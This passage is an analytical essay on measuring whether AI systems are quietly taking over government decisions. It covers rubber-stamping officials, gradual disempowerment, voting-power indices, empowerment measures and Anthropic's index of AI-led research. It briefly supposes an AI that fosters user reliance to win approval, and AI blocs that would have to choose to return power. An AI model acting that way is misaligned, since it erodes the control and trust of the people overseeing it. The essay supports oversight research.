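# Indicators for detecting the emergence of de facto AI rule

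## What de facto AI rule means and why it would be hard to notice

De facto AI rule means that AI systems determine most of what a government or other ruling body does, whatever the law says about who decides. Ministers could keep their posts, parliaments could keep voting, and humans could sign every order, even if AI systems determined what the orders said. Researchers have begun to ask what they could measure to detect this.

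In an imaginary licensing agency, an AI system reads the applications, compares them with the rules and writes the orders. The director signs every order, and nobody has refused one in the past year. The statute names the director as the person in charge, and the files are consistent with that. But the files don't show who governs in practice, because they would look the same whether the director had read each order carefully and thought it right or had signed two hundred a day without opening them.

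Whether the system or the director decides depends on what would have happened if either had chosen differently. If the system had written a refusal instead of a grant, and the refusal would have gone out just the same, then the system decided that case. If the director had wanted a stricter policy, and the drafts would have become stricter within the week, then the director still decides a good deal, even without ever sending a draft back. Both can be true in the same agency, since a director can steer the policy and have no say in individual cases. The definition does not require the AI to want power, deceive anyone or give bad orders, and an agency could work better under AI rule than it did before.

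### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a human version of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, it notes that shareholders have limited control over their board, and that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The paper attributes this gap to information, because the better informed party often decides in practice, regardless of who holds the formal right.

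In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects, or none. The boss studies the projects and learns their payoffs with probability $E$; the subordinate does so with probability $e$. If the boss knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she can't safely choose on her own, because at least one project would hurt her badly and she can't tell which. Her best move is then to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough. So the subordinate has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, even though the boss keeps her full right to say no.

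The boss keeps studying the projects until the benefit of a little more study, $(1-\alpha e)B$, no longer outweighs the extra effort. Here $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $e$ measures how well informed the subordinate is. The better informed the subordinate and the more closely their interests align, the less the boss gains from checking.

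Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. If the boss's marginal cost of study is $BE$, then $E = 1-\alpha e$. When the subordinate knows the payoffs half the time ($e = 0.5$) and the subordinate's favourite option is worth half as much to the boss as her own ($\alpha = 0.5$), the boss is informed in 75% of cases and the subordinate has real authority in 12.5%. If $e$ rises to 0.95 and $\alpha$ to 0.9, the boss is informed in 14.5% of cases and the subordinate has real authority in about 81%, even though no rule has changed and the boss is still acting sensibly.

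This becomes uncomfortable when the subordinate is an AI system, because a boss has little reason to check a capable system with roughly the right aims. Aghion and Tirole also describe two pressures that a fast drafting system would make worse: a boss with too many subordinates can't study what each one proposes, and a boss in a hurry makes only a cursory check. Parts of their model don't fit AI well. The subordinate in the model works harder when he expects to get his way, because he gets perks or a better career out of it, and software has no career. But rubber-stamping requires only that the subordinate know more than the boss and partly share the boss's aims.

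Aghion and Tirole's paper also helps in interpreting the year without refusals. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because subordinates don't make proposals they know will fail. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a boss could step in, and would on an important matter, but lets small things go to keep the subordinate motivated. So the director's clean record might reflect ignorance, restraint, or a drafting system that has learned what the director likes. Only ignorance puts the system in charge of all decisions, large and small. Aghion and Tirole also suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom the decisions benefit, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, but they say that all of this needs far more careful work.

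The example of the president also shows that an indicator of AI rule has to identify who or what makes the decisions that officials sign. Officials have never decided most of what they sign, so an indicator that only detected whether someone other than the signer had made the decision would have raised the alarm in 1997, when civil servants were making those decisions.

### How sensible delegations could add up

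*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that such gaps could spread through a whole society. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep them reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse an order.

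If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people to do it, and Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose much of their leverage as a result. Institutions would then drift towards whatever they already reward, with AI systems pursuing it more effectively than people did. Drift in one institution would increase drift in others, as when companies that have replaced their workers spend the profits on lobbying. Eventually, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, even if each one does just what its users ask.

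In the transition they describe, government closely resembles the licensing agency. Politicians ostensibly make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

People would struggle to notice de facto AI rule emerging in time to stop it, largely because no single step looks like a loss. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them leave no human really deciding anything. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes a related point in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, that the first leaders to adopt AI succeed, which pushes competitors to follow. The statistics people usually watch could all improve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine lower crime, less petty corruption and higher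 tax revenue while citizens steadily lose influence over the state. An official who grew suspicious of an AI system might need another one to check its work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until it is gone.

The argument is a chain of mechanisms supported mostly by historical analogy. The best analogy is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil money and so depends less on its citizens and can ignore them more. This supports the link between needing people and heeding them, but it doesn't show that AI will replace enough people to break the link, and nothing in the paper measures how far the process has run. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, and one objection it lists is that advanced AI may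 itself help people through the problem. Each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements for the systems they use, and run institutions able to revise the arrangement.

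Kulveit and colleagues call for collecting evidence and propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it), and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point. They also leave open where the thresholds lie, and how to tell AI that strengthens human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Fifteen months later, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) treated the same worry mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* and still found no widely accepted metrics for it.

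### Control without controlling the AI

One reply is that this is the wrong thing to watch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this view, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the AI systems that help to provide it. Likewise, a legislature that wants licences issued to competent applicants within thirty days, and gets that, would be in control of licensing whether or not the director reads the files.

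The reply is a strong one against anyone who counts each automated decision as a small loss of human control. Chin and colleagues argue that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level, because losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The director may have lost control while the legislature still has it. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts, which nobody would call AI rule.

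But under their definition, an entity in control must be able to reset its goals and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the legislature learns how licensing is going only from reports that the same AI system writes, it can't tell whether it is getting what it wants. If it votes for a different policy and the orders don't change, because nobody left at the agency understands the system well enough to alter it, then the legislature has lost the ability to reset the goal, and the good results of earlier years were partly luck. So the reply leaves open whether anyone with the right to change course still could.

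A public quarrel in November 2026 concerned much the same point. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

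Amodei called Axios's portrayal absurd. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

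The heads of the leading companies say publicly that people should stay in charge, and they keep selling systems that do more of the work. Amodei's distinction is sensible but gets hard to apply in a place like the licensing agency. Writing one order is a task, but writing all of them for years, with no one able to write them differently, is close to governing. No order obviously marks the change, and a promise to keep humans in control is hard to check until somebody says what would count as breaking it.

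### What an indicator has to do

An indicator is observable evidence of something that can't be observed directly, such as real authority. To gather evidence of real authority, one can count refusals, time how long a file stays open on a screen, or switch the system off for a day and watch what the staff do.

Safety engineers distinguish between leading and lagging indicators. According to *Performance indicators* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, leading indicators give some measure of whether risk controls are adequate before a problem occurs, and lagging indicators show how the controls performed once one has occurred. At a chemical plant, overdue valve inspections are a leading indicator and leaks are a lagging one. At the licensing agency, a lagging indicator would be the discovery that no one can carry out a new minister's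 order to change policy. A leading one might be the number of staff each year who can still draft a sound order unaided. If lost authority is hard to win back, lagging indicators come too late to be much help, which is why Boudreaux, in the RAND interview, emphasizes trends in how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide its remit is.

Nobody has yet documented a complete case of de facto AI rule, so for now the claim that any indicator gives early warning of it rests on theory. A plant manager, by contrast, can learn from past accidents which early signs came before trouble.

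An indicator is valid when it tracks the thing it is meant to measure, rather than something related that is easier to count. The oil company BP is the standard cautionary example. A panel that examined safety at its American refineries concluded that reliance on lagging indicators had impaired BP's ability to detect deterioration. Hopkins (2009), who quotes the passage, thinks it confuses that fault with a different one, which is that companies had assumed figures on personal safety (injuries to individual workers) also measured process safety (the risk of fires and explosions). The injury count measured personal safety well, but slips and falls can decline while a refinery grows more dangerous.

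The share of government orders signed by a human is a poor indicator of AI rule. If the director of a licensing agency signs every order, that share is 100% whether the director studies the orders or never looks at them. A valid indicator has to distinguish these two cases. It also has to avoid flagging an agency that has merely bought a useful tool, since good service from an AI does not by itself amount to rule.

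The main candidate indicators fall into five groups. The first is the share of consequential decisions that AI makes, meaning decisions that change people's rights, money, safety or freedom, or that set the rules for many later ones. The second is how much AI controls the drafts and options that reach officials, since officials can't choose an option they never see. The third is the behaviour of approvers, the people whose formal consent an AI's output needs, including how often they overturn it and whether they catch errors that a tester has planted. The fourth is how much a core service would lose if a particular system were withdrawn, and the fifth is how much of the normal work staff could still do to an acceptable standard without AI.

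## Mathematical measures of who holds the deciding power

There are two main ways to quantify deciding power. One is to list the groups whose agreement would settle a choice and see who belongs to them. The other is to work out how many goals a given person could still reach. Both give exact answers for a small committee or a toy world, but they are much harder to use on a ministry because somebody first has to write down how it really makes decisions.

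### Coalitions on a five-seat board

Moon and Boudreaux built their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a choice, but no two can, so each group of three is a minimal coalition. A group of four isn't minimal because it could lose a member and still settle the choice. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions.

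Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who is in them. On the all-human board, each person belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, and each of these coalitions has three members, all human.

If two of the five seats go to AI systems, one of the ten minimal coalitions is still all human, six have two humans and one AI, and three have one human and two AIs. The average human share across the ten is 60%, but this always equals the human share of the seats when every seat carries one vote, so it adds little here. The breakdown is more informative because it shows that three coalitions now need only one human, whereas before the change nothing could pass without the agreement of three.

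In the model, AI could erode human agency in three ways, each with a different effect on the board's figures. Human disenfranchisement means fewer humans have a role in the decision. If the board shrinks from five people to three, any two can decide, so the minimal coalitions get smaller but remain entirely human. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain deciding power of their own, as they did by taking the two seats. This changes who is in the coalitions but not their size. Agenda control means an AI shapes which options the humans get to consider. An AI can do this without a seat, so anyone counting votes would still find ten minimal coalitions of three humans.

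The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Short of that, a group can be decisive for some choices and not others. *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, a 2016 paper on combining the beliefs of several parties, makes a similar distinction between coalitions that are only locally decisive and those that are decisive outright. If an outright decisive coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator.

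The board reaches the end state if a third seat goes to AI and the three systems are copies that always vote together. The humans in the other two seats can still vote, but their votes no longer affect the board's decisions. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives one reason such a state would be hard to leave: the AIs would have to decide to give power back.

However, human systems can also reach this end state. A board of five humans that requires unanimity has exactly one minimal coalition, made up of all five members, and a country with a human autocrat also has exactly one. Closeness to the end state is evidence of AI rule only when combined with the figures on who is in the coalition.

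### Voting power when AIs vote alike

A member of a voting body can have votes but no power, as Luxembourg did in the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972. Petróczy (2025) gives this example in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, a study of voting at the International Monetary Fund. The Banzhaf index is the usual tool for detecting gaps between votes and power. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

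A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. Let $\eta_i$ be the number of coalitions to which member $i$ is critical, and let $n$ be the number of members. The absolute Banzhaf index is $\eta_i/2^{n-1}$, which is the chance that member $i$ settles the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. The normalised index is $\eta_i/\sum_j \eta_j$, which divides member $i$'s count by the total for all members so that the indices add up to 100%.

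Suppose the board's two AIs are copies of one system and always vote the same way. They then act as a single member with two votes, alongside three humans with one vote each. Three votes still win. The count goes like this:

| Winning coalition | Number of such coalitions | Times the AI pair is critical | Times a human is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pair and one human | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI pair and two humans | 3 | 3 | 0 |
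| AI pair and three humans | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three humans without the AI pair | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The AI pair has six of the twelve critical positions, so it holds 50% of the voting power with 40% of the seats. Each human has two of the twelve, or one sixth. Each human's chance of casting the deciding vote has dropped to 25%, from 37.5% when all five members voted independently.

With one AI on the board, AI holds 20% of the power. A second copy raises that to 50% and a third to 100%, though each step adds only one seat. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics could help detect this kind of nonlinear acceleration.

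Real AI systems probably won't agree on everything. If the two AIs agree 90% of the time, each human's chance of casting the deciding vote is 27.5%, close to the figure for perfect copies. An auditor should therefore check how often the board's AI members agree, as well as how many there are. The humans' independence matters just as much. If one of them always follows the AI pair, the three together settle every vote. Real deference can be strong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which experts went with an AI agent's randomly assigned lean on 86% of analytical decisions, though the agent had no vote.

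The calculation can include agenda control by treating the AI as a sixth member whose consent every proposal needs before three of the five humans can pass it. The AI then accounts for 16 of the 46 instances in which a member's vote is critical, which gives it about 35% of the power, and each human has 13%. This requires knowing that the AI really can keep proposals off the table, which is hard to establish.

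A single index can also fail to show a veto. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions, at least in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance and military applications. The five-seat board could meet such a requirement by raising its threshold from three votes to four. Every winning coalition would then contain at least two humans, and the AI pair's share of the Banzhaf power would fall from 50% to 40%. But the AI pair would gain a veto, because the three humans could no longer pass anything without it, including a motion to take back its seats. A rule requiring human participation would need a companion rule that lets humans act without the AI.

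In large bodies, the result depends heavily on the choice of index. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. Each member's score is the share of those orders in which their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. On the five-seat board with the AI pair, both indices come to 50%. But Petróczy also works out a case in which one member has 20% of the votes, 200 small members share the rest equally, and a majority wins. The large member has 97.7% of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index and 24.9% on Shapley–Shubik.

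The Banzhaf figure is so high because 200 voters deciding independently by coin toss nearly always split close to evenly, leaving the large member to decide the outcome. Petróczy prefers this index for bodies like this, citing earlier findings that Shapley–Shubik tends to understate the largest member's actual influence. If one AI model determined the votes of a fifth of a large legislature, the Banzhaf index would indicate near-total control, while Shapley–Shubik would indicate a modest advantage. However, the Banzhaf result depends mostly on the coin-toss assumption, which doesn't hold when legislators vote with their parties.

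### Counting the goals a person can still reach

Voting power is not much help with people who never vote on anything, such as an applicant for a licence or a director who signs orders alone. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by what a person could achieve. They want AI systems to preserve human power as an objective, but their formula can also serve as a measure:

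$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $h$ is a person, $s$ is the present state of the world, and $\mathcal{G}_h$ is the set of goals that person might have. $C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting at 2, is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two gambles. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so a person who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits.

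The director of the licensing agency signs every order in each of the following three cases, but has a different amount of power in each. Suppose the director might want any of four policies: keep the present rules, tighten them, loosen them, or exempt small firms. If the AI's drafts would promptly follow whichever policy the director asked for, the director has 2 bits of power. If the drafts would stay the same whatever the director asked, only the present rules are attainable and the director has 0 bits. If each of the three changes would take effect half the time, the sum of the squared probabilities is $1+3\times 0.25=1.75$, and the director has $\log_2 1.75 \approx 0.8$ bits.

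An earlier version of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), accounts for what people know, how well they can reason and how others behave. By this measure, a right of appeal that nobody understands adds little to anyone's power. Heitzig and Potham also find that a very long menu of options can reduce a person's power, because people make more mistakes when choosing from it.

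Empowerment, an older measure from 2005, leaves out a person's goals. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from the person's actions to future states of the world, or roughly how many distinguishable futures the person could bring about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this measure can go badly wrong.

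In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot determines which controls respond. Under one robot policy, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each move, or none, but cannot reach any goal. This gives 512 possible futures, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work and the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty, but there are only 13 distinguishable futures, or about 3.7 bits. The first policy therefore scores higher on empowerment, even though it is useless to the person. A ministry could end up in a similar state if officials could change the wording, layout and timing of every order but not who gets a licence.

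Outcomes can also vary with what people want without being what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface that swaps two goals, so that anyone pursuing one gets the other. An observer could learn as much about the person's goal from the outcome as before the swap (0.9 bits in both cases), but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. An auditor therefore has to check that an AI's drafts change in the direction officials wanted, because checking only that the drafts change when officials ask would miss this problem.

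POWER, a measure by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, averages how well an agent could do across many possible objectives. The average requires weighting the objectives, and critics argue that the theorems built on POWER depend heavily on the choice of weights. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tries to avoid weights by comparing sets of futures. A person in position A is at least as powerful as a person in position B if A's options include every future that B could bring about. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, someone rich but housebound and someone poor but mobile can each do things that the other can't. Any reasonable single-number measure will agree with this ranking wherever it applies, so such measures can disagree only about the unranked pairs, and ranking those requires a judgment about which options matter more.

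Oberman then asks how much value a person who takes advice from an AI can still guarantee themselves, whatever the AI says. In the smallest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't, and would always pick the hard one if left alone. If they follow the AI's advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, they can guarantee themselves only $1-\varepsilon$ of the value they would get alone, or 70% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The guarantee falls by the same amount even if the advice is excellent, because the calculation assumes the worst advice the AI could give.

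Oberman's measure conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's formula, which calculates a person's power from what the AI would actually do. If a drafting system writes whatever policy the director wants, their formula gives the director the full 2 bits, however rarely the director checks its work. Under Oberman's measure, the director loses power as the checking stops. Both seem relevant to AI rule. Heitzig and Potham's formula concerns whether the director could get a different policy by wanting one, while Oberman's measure concerns what would happen if the system started writing different orders.

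Oberman's model also gives a reason to repeat the measurement, because reliance grows with use and an AI rewarded for users' approval can gain by encouraging it. In a worked example, the best strategy for such an AI never includes building up reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. Low deference when an agency installs a system is therefore a poor guide to deference a year later.

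Another problem with all the goal-based measures is that human power and AI power can rise together. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. Heitzig and Potham accept that a system designed to increase human power might inadvertently gain even more for itself. So the score can rise even as AI systems decide more and more of what a government does. Banzhaf shares don't have this problem, because one member's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks.

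### What the calculations need

A Banzhaf index calculated from the licensing agency's statute would assign the director 100% of the power. The statute gives the decision to the director alone, so the director is the only minimal winning coalition. This correctly measures formal authority, which was never in doubt. Measuring real authority would require entering the coalitions that decide outcomes in practice, but those are what the calculation was supposed to reveal.

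Even where there is a formal vote, it's easy to get the rules wrong. Banzhaf wanted to show that the county board of Nassau, New York, was unfair. He assumed a measure needed 16 of the 30 votes to pass, and calculated that three of the six members, including Oyster Bay with three votes, had no power. The threshold was actually 19, which gives Oyster Bay 18% of the Banzhaf power, as much as a member with seven votes. The board was a small public body with numbered votes, whereas most government decisions pass through drafting, legal review, budget checks and a signature, and nobody has written down how many objections it takes to stop one.

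Moon and Boudreaux think their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, and they want organisations to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The mathematics could keep such audits consistent from one agency to the next, but finding out who is really in the coalitions would still take fieldwork.

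The goal-based measures need even more information. Heitzig and Potham's formula requires a model of the world's possible states and the probability of moving between them, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. They say that exact calculation becomes impossible when the world model is too large, and plan to develop approximations. They also warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. That risk seems serious if the organisation that builds the models also runs the AI.

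Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a more practical measure that needs only two statistics from records of people using a system. The first is how often people get what they were trying to get. The second is the average share of possible goals that an outcome satisfies, intended or not, which is the success rate to expect by chance. For example, if a person might want any of four policies and exactly one is in force at a time, the chance rate is 25%. They use the gap between the two rates to calculate a minimum for how much the outcomes depend on the person's goals. In this example, the minimum is about 1.4 bits out of a possible 2 if the success rate is 90%, and zero if it is 25%.

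An agency could try this by asking officials to write down what they want before they see the AI's draft. The result would depend on the list of goals, how long the agency waits before judging success, and whether the officials' wishes came from an earlier conversation with the AI. The minimum also rises above zero if people do worse than chance, as with the swapped interface, so the agency would have to interpret it together with the success rate.

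Governments can rarely supply these inputs, so practical indicators have to stand in for the mathematical quantities. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that approvers reject or materially change, roughly indicates how often the approver is critical to the outcome. A trial period without the AI gives some idea of what officials could still guarantee on their own. Both indicators are approximate because records rarely show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

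## The share of consequential decisions that AI makes

The most direct indicator of de facto AI rule would be the share of consequential decisions that AI makes. To calculate it, an auditor lists the decisions a body makes in a year, grades AI's part in each, weights each by how much it matters, and divides AI's weighted part by the total weight:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of decision $i$, and $a_i$ is AI's part in it, from 0 if people did everything to 1 if AI decided alone. The result depends heavily on how the auditor lists the decisions, grades AI's part in each and weights them.

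### Listing and grading the decisions

Decisions have no natural unit. If the director of a licensing agency approves a batch of 500 orders with one click, an auditor could count one decision or 500. If an engineer changes the score below which the system refuses applicants, the log shows a single change, though it may decide thousands of later cases. A count of log entries therefore partly measures how the software divides up its log. Weighting the entries fixes the batch problem if a batch of 500 orders gets the same total weight as 500 single orders.

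For grading, the most developed scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI made a similar list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The levels carry over to a government office fairly easily:

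| Level | AI's part in the task | What it might look like at the licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A clerk reads the file and writes the order |
| 1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience | A clerk asks a chatbot which form applies |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person reviews everything | AI summarises the file; a clerk checks the summary and writes the order |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls | AI drafts the findings; a clerk decides whether to grant |
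| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | AI writes the whole order; the director approves it |
| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | The order goes out without anyone seeing it |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The scale is also hard to use for detecting AI rule because it grades who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. A system that translated every foreign certificate from start to finish would rate at least a 4 on that task without deciding who gets a licence. The agency whose director signs two hundred unread orders a day looks like level 4 on paper, because a person approves each order, but it is in effect at level 5. The agency's description of its own workflow usually won't reveal the difference.

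The levels are also ranked, but the distances between them are unknown, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as much autonomy as level 2. An auditor can treat each level as a fifth of the way to full autonomy, or can pick a cut-off and count every decision at or above it as made by AI. These methods can produce very different shares from the same ratings.

### Weighting them

Suppose that in one year AI decides 9,900 permit applications and people make 100 policy choices. By count, AI's share is 99%. If each permit decision has a weight of 1 and each policy choice a weight of 1,000, AI's share of the total weight is 9,900 out of 109,900, or about 9%.

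Both figures are correct, and either could go in a headline. The difference matters even more when something changes. Suppose AI takes over ten of the hundred policy choices the following year:

| Weight of one policy choice | AI's share in the first year | AI's share in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 99 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 18.1% |

When AI takes over a tenth of all policymaking, its share of decisions hardly changes in a plain count but doubles under the heaviest weighting. A plain count is therefore close to useless for detecting the change that matters most here. But heavy weights can hide large changes in low-weight decisions such as permits. If people had settled half of the permits in the first year, AI's share at a weight of 1,000 would have been 4.5% instead of 9%. AI could take over nearly five thousand applicants' cases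 from people, and the indicator would rise by less than five points.

Policy decisions and decisions on individual cases are hard to weight partly because they overlap. If the policy is to grant a permit to anyone with a valid certificate, it has already settled nearly every case, and the individual permits deserve little weight. If the policy is to grant permits to suitable applicants, whoever handles the cases decides what "suitable" means, and those decisions deserve much of the weight. A decision's weight should therefore reflect how much it could still change the outcome, given the decisions already made. When AI handles the cases, its share can rise without any new delegation if a legislature starts writing vaguer laws.

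The agency that runs the system is a poor candidate to set the weights, since it can make AI's share look small by giving enormous weights to policy choices made by people. The company that supplies the system also has a stake in the figure. An elected legislature has the best claim to set the weights, because they are judgments about public importance, which technical skill can't supply. But legislators won't grade thousands of decision types. A workable division might be for the legislature to set the criteria (how many people a decision affects, how much money is involved, how hard it is to reverse, and whether it binds later decisions) and for an independent audit office to apply them before anyone has seen which decisions AI makes. Applicants and claimants should have some say as well, because a ministry may give little weight to refusing a licence that someone needs to earn a living.

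An auditor could also publish the result without settling the argument over weights, by reporting the break-even weight. In the first year of the example, people hold more than half of the deciding as long as one policy choice is worth more than 99 permits, and readers can judge for themselves whether it is. If AI then takes over ten policy choices, the break-even weight rises to 123.75, because the 90 choices left to people now have to outweigh ten policy choices as well as the permits. The auditor could track that figure from year to year without any official weights.

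### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

The fullest attempt so far to measure such a share is an index, published by Anthropic in September 2026, of how much of the company's research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. The index covers research inside a company, so it does not directly measure AI's role in government. It appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, together with measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

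*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its work records for July 2026, its Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level on Epoch AI's scale.

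In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

The same ratings can support a figure of zero, 26% or more than 90%, depending on whether the cut-off is level 5, 4 or 3. If each level counts as a fifth of the way to full autonomy, the average is roughly 60%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) uses the level 4 cut-off in its headline, a reasonable choice because level 4 is where people stop making the ongoing decisions and start supervising. But anyone comparing two organisations would need to know that both used the same cut-off.

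The rise since February is more informative than the level, because a grader that is consistently too generous or too strict will get the level wrong but can still get the direction right. But the grader's evidence changes too. AI agents leave detailed logs of what they do, whereas a person thinking about an experiment on a walk leaves none, so as agents do more, the records may overstate their contribution by a growing amount. This seems unlikely to explain most of a change from under 1% to 26%, but it could matter for smaller changes.

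It is less clear how well the index measures who makes decisions, as opposed to who does the work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a task can reach level 4 without AI making any such decision. An AI that builds a requested dataset from start to finish leads that task, even though the person who requested it chose the direction. If the 378 most specific categories all counted equally and choosing the direction of research were one of them, it would make up under 0.3% of the total, so the company could hand that choice to AI completely and the index would hardly move.

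The index also has the problem of self-reporting, because the company's own model grades the company's own work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check figures like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early outside look at a related question, was published with most of its key evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

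A ministry using this method would have an advantage over a laboratory, because statutes already list many of the decisions its officials have the power to make. It could sample from that list as well as from its work records, so an important but rarely used power, such as suspending a whole class of licences, would appear in the index even in a year when nobody used it.

### Counting ends and means apart

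Letting AI write all of a company's code is very different from letting AI decide what the company builds. The best data on this difference come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which studies about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In Claude Code, a person types instructions and the model edits files and runs commands.

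An AI classifier read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

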